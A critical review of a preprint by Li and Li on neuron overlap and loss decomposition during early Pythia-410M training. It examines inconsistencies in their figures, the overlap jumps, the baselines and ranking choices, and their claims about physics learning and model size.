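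The chart describes each domain's line as the mean over its tasks. But a mean can't be lower than its lowest value, and the language figure of −1.77 is lower than the irregular-noun task's −1.23. The figures would be consistent if each line were a sum. The irregular-noun task would then supply about 70 percent of the language total, if both figures come from the same step, and the other seven tasks would supply only −0.54 between them. The language line would also add up eight tasks, while the lines for the other domains would add up four and two. Even so, the average language task would be at −0.22, well outside the range for physics and theory of mind, so the difference between domains does not depend on the error.

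Li and Li give no separate totals for subject-verb agreement, word categories, or the invented words that test plural endings, so the language result could come mostly from nouns that follow "this" and "these". If so, it would not show that the model was learning language in general.

### A correction to the adjective task

Li and Li first recorded the adjective task's total as always positive, which would mean the neurons were, on balance, increasing the task's loss. They concluded that the model had permanently excluded the task from learning. When they measured it again, the total was negative at step 1 (−0.037) and in 69 of the 80 steps from 86 to 165. They withdrew the claim and now describe the model as learning the task late and weakly, with scores about a tenth the size of those for the main pair.

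They deserve credit for the correction, but it concerns the sign of the total, which the whole argument depends on. They report no similar second measurement for physics or theory of mind. The new values also show that they are loose about which tasks count as barely being learned. The adjective total fell as low as −0.34, which is more than a quarter of the figure for irregular nouns and further from zero than the figure for the whole language domain at the start.

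### The physics loss fell

The most direct evidence about physics is in an appendix, where Li and Li report that the loss on the physical tasks fell from 5.545 at step 1 to 5.142 at step 85, which they call nearly flat. In their plan for a larger model, they count a domain as learned only if its loss falls steadily to below 90 percent of its starting value. The physics loss fell to 92.7 percent, narrowly missing that threshold.

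Still, a fall of 0.403 means that the typical probability of the right answer became 1.5 times as high. This could happen without any physical reasoning. The worked examples in each prompt contain both possible answers, such as "floats" and "sinks", so the model may only have made both words more likely, reducing what Ruscio and colleagues call leakage.

That explanation supports Li and Li's view that the model was not learning physics, but it does not support the decomposition, because the loss on physics fell and the total did not reflect it. A flat total for theory of mind is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed there.

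The starting value of 5.545 is also strange. An untrained network should start near 10.8, and one very small update could not cut this in half. To three decimal places, 5.545 is eight times the natural logarithm of 2, which is the loss of an even guess between two answers. The figure may therefore be the summed loss of eight such guesses, such as four tasks with two prompts each. In that case the loss ignores the rest of the vocabulary, so a general rise in the probability of the answer words could not explain the fall. The probability of the right answer would have risen from 50 to about 52.6 percent, perhaps because the model had begun to associate words like "rubber" and "bounces". Li and Li do not define the loss, so one can't tell which account is right.

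The same appendix reports that the typical size of a neuron's physics score shrank about tenfold, from 0.00003 to 0.000003. These are presumably averages of absolute values, because a signed average of 0.00003 over 98,304 neurons would give a total of 2.9, far outside the reported range. The main text reports no trend in the physics total. Both can be true if positive and negative scores canceled throughout, in which case the total stayed flat while individual scores changed a lot. The tenfold fall means that the network's response to the physics questions was changing, but it isn't evidence of learning, since smaller gradients or smaller activations could cause it.

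Li and Li could settle much of this with the data they have. They saved the model after every step, so they could run it on all 14 tasks and report loss and accuracy for each. They conclude that overlap grows only where the loss is falling, but they give no loss figures for the language tasks. They could also use the saved models to compute Loss Change Allocation, which directly measures each neuron's contribution to the change in loss.

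They also report no ablation to check the decomposition. Their evidence that these scores reflect real effects comes from studies of fully trained models, where the errors can still be large. The estimates may be more accurate near a network's random starting point, if the network responds more simply there, but nobody has tested this on their runs.

### Two jumps in overlap

The other half of the argument is about shared neurons. In run 2, the overlap of the main pair stayed between 13 and 16 percent for the first 17 steps. It rose by 6.7 percentage points between steps 18 and 19, then fluctuated between 24 and 44 percent. Between steps 79 and 80 it rose by another 15.4 points, reaching 53 to 61 percent. Run 1 had similar jumps of 8.0 points around steps 23 to 25 and 14.2 points at steps 74 to 75.

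Li and Li judge whether a jump is unusual by dividing it by the typical variation from one step to the next. Using the variation in the quiet first 17 steps, the two jumps in run 2 are 8.9 and 20.4 standard deviations. Using the variation in the whole run, the second is 6.2. They don't give the whole-run figure for the first jump, but it works out to about 2.7 from their numbers. Overlap rose by more than that at step 23, during what they call a plateau, so the second jump is much better established than the first.

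Another event makes even the second jump harder to interpret. Around steps 114 to 116, the overlap fell by 15.1 points and then rose by 14.9. This change was as large as the second jump but reversed almost at once, and Li and Li have no explanation for it. Part of the problem may be that they alternated between two measurement slots on odd and even steps, which they say creates a false two-step rhythm in the data that they did not remove. An alternating error can't produce a lasting rise like the one after step 80, but it can exaggerate the difference between neighboring steps, which they use to detect jumps.

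The cause of the jumps is unknown. The learning rate rose 3.3-fold between the first and second jumps, while the size of the jump rose only 2.4-fold, so Li and Li argue that the learning-rate schedule does not explain it. They did not test this by training a model with a different schedule. They leave open whether an unusual stretch of training text set off the second jump. If both runs used the same text in the same order, a single unusual batch should have affected them at the same step, yet the jumps came five steps apart.

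The neurons in the overlap kept changing. Over the first 85 steps of run 2, the set shared by the main pair included 2,303 different neurons at one point or another, and only 165 were in it at both step 24 and step 80. Li and Li write that these 165 made up at least 90 percent of the shared set for most of the time. This can't be right by their own counts, because another 353 neurons had joined by step 80, when the 165 were only 32 percent of the set. They may mean that 90 percent of the 165 were still in the set.

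*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports a similar mix of stable grouping and changing membership in OLMoE, a larger model in which each token uses only some of several parallel feed-forward blocks. At its earliest public checkpoint, overlap was 70.5 percent within domains and 20.8 percent across them, and the gap stayed near 50 points for the rest of training. But the ranking of the neurons changed considerably, with a correlation of only 0.337 between the first and last pre-training checkpoints. These results agree with Li and Li's finding that grouping appears early and does not depend on a fixed set of neurons. However, the earliest checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Li and Li's model was trained on, so it can't show whether the grouping began before or after OLMoE learned the domains.

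### Overlap before any training

At step 0, with random weights, the main pair already overlapped by 15.3 percent, or 3.6 times the baseline. The two pairs that include the adjective task overlapped by less than 3 percent. After one step, the main pair's overlap was 14.0 percent in one run and 14.2 percent in the other, and it was similar with other random starting weights. Li and Li call the map "pre-carved". Because an untrained network has learned nothing, only growth in the overlap could be a sign of learning.

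Much of the early overlap probably comes from the prompts. In the regular and irregular tasks, they usually end in a word like "this" or "these", which is where Li and Li measure the neurons. Pythia's feed-forward blocks work alongside attention instead of after it, so a neuron in the first layer receives only the current token. Its activation therefore changes by the same amount between "this" and "these" in both tasks. The gradients vary between tasks, but some neurons will still rank highly in both. Between 39 and 45 percent of the neurons for these two tasks were in the first layer.

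In the adjective task, both prompts end with the same adjective, such as "bad". First-layer neurons therefore show no difference in activation and must score exactly zero. Li and Li found these zero scores and treat them as an unsolved problem.

One of their experiments seems to count against this explanation. They put a random word or a punctuation mark between "these" and the noun, and about 410 first-layer neurons stayed in the set, compared with 428 before. If the added token was the same in both prompts, the number should have dropped to zero. They do not say whether it was, so it is unclear whether the result contradicts the explanation.

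If the explanation is right, it also affects the baseline. The adjective task can't share any first-layer neurons with the other two, which keeps the overlap of those pairs low. The 3.6 figure therefore compares two tasks that end in the same words with pairs of tasks that don't. Li and Li describe the baseline as independent of the task, but it comes from three tasks on one point of English grammar. This doesn't undermine the growth they report, from 15.3 percent overlap to 53.6 percent at step 85, because dividing both numbers by the same constant doesn't change the ratio between them.

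The near-zero physics total may also reflect how the decomposition was computed. Li and Li report that the adjective task had no first-layer neurons in its top set under the loss decomposition either. This is odd if the score compares a neuron's activation with zero, because the word "bad" activates first-layer neurons in both prompts. It would make sense if they had used the difference in activation between the prompts there too. The totals would then estimate the effect of swapping neurons' activations between prompts, not of removing the neurons. The physical prompts all end in "Answer:", so any difference at that token would have to arrive through attention, which has learned little by step 165, and a physics total near zero would be almost unavoidable. But their formula uses the plain activation, so this is only a suspicion.

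Li and Li also do not mention discarding the prompt pairs that the model got wrong, a step that Han and colleagues took. That step would leave very few pairs early in training, so Li and Li's early rankings must mostly describe which neurons push the model toward an answer it can't yet give.

### Different yardsticks for language and physics

Li and Li argue that neuron sets depart from the baseline only in a domain the model is learning. For language, they divide the overlap of the main pair by the fixed baseline from step 1, and this ratio rises from 3.3 to 12.7. For physics, they divide the average overlap among the physical tasks by the average overlap between physical and other tasks at the same step. This second ratio has a median of 1.02 and is between 0.8 and 1.25 at 81 of 85 steps.

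The second test is harder to pass because its baseline, the overlap between domains, was itself growing. The Jaccard index went from 6.0 to 17.8 percent between language and physics, from 1.8 to 6.4 percent between language and theory of mind, and from 2.9 to 8.6 percent between physics and theory of mind. Li and Li don't label the two ends of each range, but they appear to be early and late steps. If the overlap between physical tasks and other domains about tripled while their ratio stayed at 1.02, the overlap among physical tasks must have about tripled too. Physics would then also have shown an increase against the fixed baseline used for language.

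This means that neurons came to overlap in domains that Li and Li count as unlearned. It does not mean that the model was forming a separate group of neurons for physics, and they have good evidence that it wasn't. For a fair comparison, they would need to report the same ratio for all eight language tasks.

Physics also had a burst at steps 19 to 23, when the elasticity and buoyancy tasks shared 39.5 to 49.9 percent of their neurons and the physics ratio peaked at 1.65. That is at least as much overlap as the main language pair had at the same time, in the steps after its first jump. Li and Li discount the physics burst because it involved only two tasks and faded immediately. That is fair, but the language evidence also comes from only two tasks, and in run 1 their overlap fell back to 19 percent at steps 34 to 35 before it recovered.

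The adjective task is a different kind of exception. It belongs to the language domain, but its overlap with the main pair stayed low. Li and Li can answer that the model was hardly learning the task, so their hypothesis predicts low overlap. The hypothesis would then be about single tasks, and the evidence would no longer concern domains.

### The choice of ranking

The results also depend on how one ranks the neurons. Li and Li tried keeping the neurons with the highest positive scores and keeping those with the largest scores of either sign. For the same task, the two sets had a Jaccard index of at most 0.28, so they shared no more than about 435 of 983 neurons. Positive scores are the sensible choice for finding neurons that help, and Li and Li committed to them in a written protocol and never mixed the two rankings. But Li and Li do not show whether the jumps would appear with the other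 ranking.

For physics, the result depends on how neurons are ranked. With positive swap scores, the physical tasks first depart from the baseline around step 19. With gradient size, they do so around step 91, and with a related gradient measure, they almost never do. Li and Li list this discrepancy as unresolved. Even for the adjective task alone, the neurons ranked highest by swap score and by loss decomposition overlapped by only 18 percent at first and 40 percent later, so the two halves of their argument concern largely different neurons.

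Li and Li also compared the size of the training gradients. The neurons that the main pair shared had a total gradient 2.25 times that of the adjective task's neurons, rising to 2.73 times. Random sets of the same size differed much less. But the two groups' weights moved by about the same amount, because the optimizer adjusts each step to the recent size of the gradients. The difference in gradients had no visible effect on training, and Li and Li do not claim that it caused the grouping. The difference may partly reflect depth, since the adjective task's neurons were in later layers and the paper doesn't mention matching the random sets by layer.

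### What other Pythia runs were learning at this stage

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested when Pythia-410M learns subject-verb agreement. They studied ten training runs, using pairs like "The key to the cabinet", which calls for "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which calls for "are". Through step 512, every model got both right in less than 2 percent of pairs, because the models always preferred the singular verb. By step 2,000, the median was 96.9 percent. According to *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs, Pythia models encode most linguistic information between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

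At step 165, a model like Li and Li's probably could not do this kind of grammar at all. Their main tasks are easier because the noun comes right after "this" or "these", so a model can solve them by learning which words tend to follow which.

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, found that Pythia models generally start by preferring whichever form of a verb is more frequent. Between about steps 128 and 512, they start to prefer the form that agrees with the word just before the verb, even when that word is the wrong noun, as in "the athletes near the bike knows". Average accuracy hardly improves until steps 256 to 512. These results support Li and Li's finding that progress on the adjective task comes late, because there the model has to look back one word further. They also suggest that what Li and Li call learning language is, at this stage,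 mostly learning the frequencies of words and word pairs. Li and Li reject a similar explanation for the first-layer neurons, but they rely on the insertion experiment, which is hard to interpret.

Word frequency could also explain part of the gap between domains. Words like "boy" and "men" are more common than "dissolves" and "bounces". A model that is still learning frequencies will improve on common words first. Li and Li suggest that word frequency may explain the gradient differences among their three noun tasks, and say that checking this would take no extra resources, but they have not checked it. Matching the answer words by frequency across domains would be a useful extension.

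Accuracy tests have a clear starting point, which overlap lacks. *Fifty shapes of BLiMP* (Bunzeck and Zarrieß, 2024) used a standard set of grammar tests, from which Han and colleagues later took six of their language tasks. An untrained model scored 51 percent, where guessing gives 50, and the fully trained Pythia-410M scored 82 percent. A single total for language would hide differences between individual tests, since more than a fifth of their learning curves in the Pythia models were erratic or got worse.

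The set of neurons that matter for a task can also change while the model's ability stays the same. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by activation times a modified gradient, then looked for the smallest top-ranked set that passed two tests. Setting these neurons to their average values had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb, and swapping in their values from another sentence had to move the preference at least halfway to its value on that sentence. Pythia-1B had learned the task by step 2,000, but this set had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. Most of the 21 neurons were also in the larger sets. A change in which neurons matter, or how many, is not enough to show that a model is learning, even when interventions have confirmed that the neurons matter.

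### The claim about larger models

Li and Li suggest that a model must reach a certain size before it can learn physics and form a group of neurons for it. They report that the physical tasks do not form a group at 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters but do at 2.8 billion. They call the 2.8-billion result "relayed evidence" from the official Pythia checkpoints, give no figures for it, and say that it still needs confirmation. They have not trained a model of this size.

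The comparison may also confuse the effect of model size with the effect of training length. Their own 410-million-parameter model had trained for at most 165 steps, and they do not say how long the official checkpoints had trained. If the 2.8-billion-parameter model had finished its training, it would have had hundreds of times as much text from which to learn physics. Checking the finished 410-million-parameter model, which is public, would separate the two explanations.

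For their own 2.8-billion-parameter model, Li and Li have so far only registered a plan. It starts with 50 training steps, fewer than the small model needed to reach its second jump, and leaves the physics test for a later, longer run. The model will pass that test if its physics loss first falls steadily to below 90 percent of the starting value, and overlap among the physical tasks then rises above 1.5 times the baseline for at least five steps without falling back. This is a better test than the one in the preprint because it measures learning by the loss. Better guesses at the answer words would still count as learning physics, unless the loss compares only the two possible answers.

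No revised version, published reply or independent replication of the preprint seems to have appeared so far.
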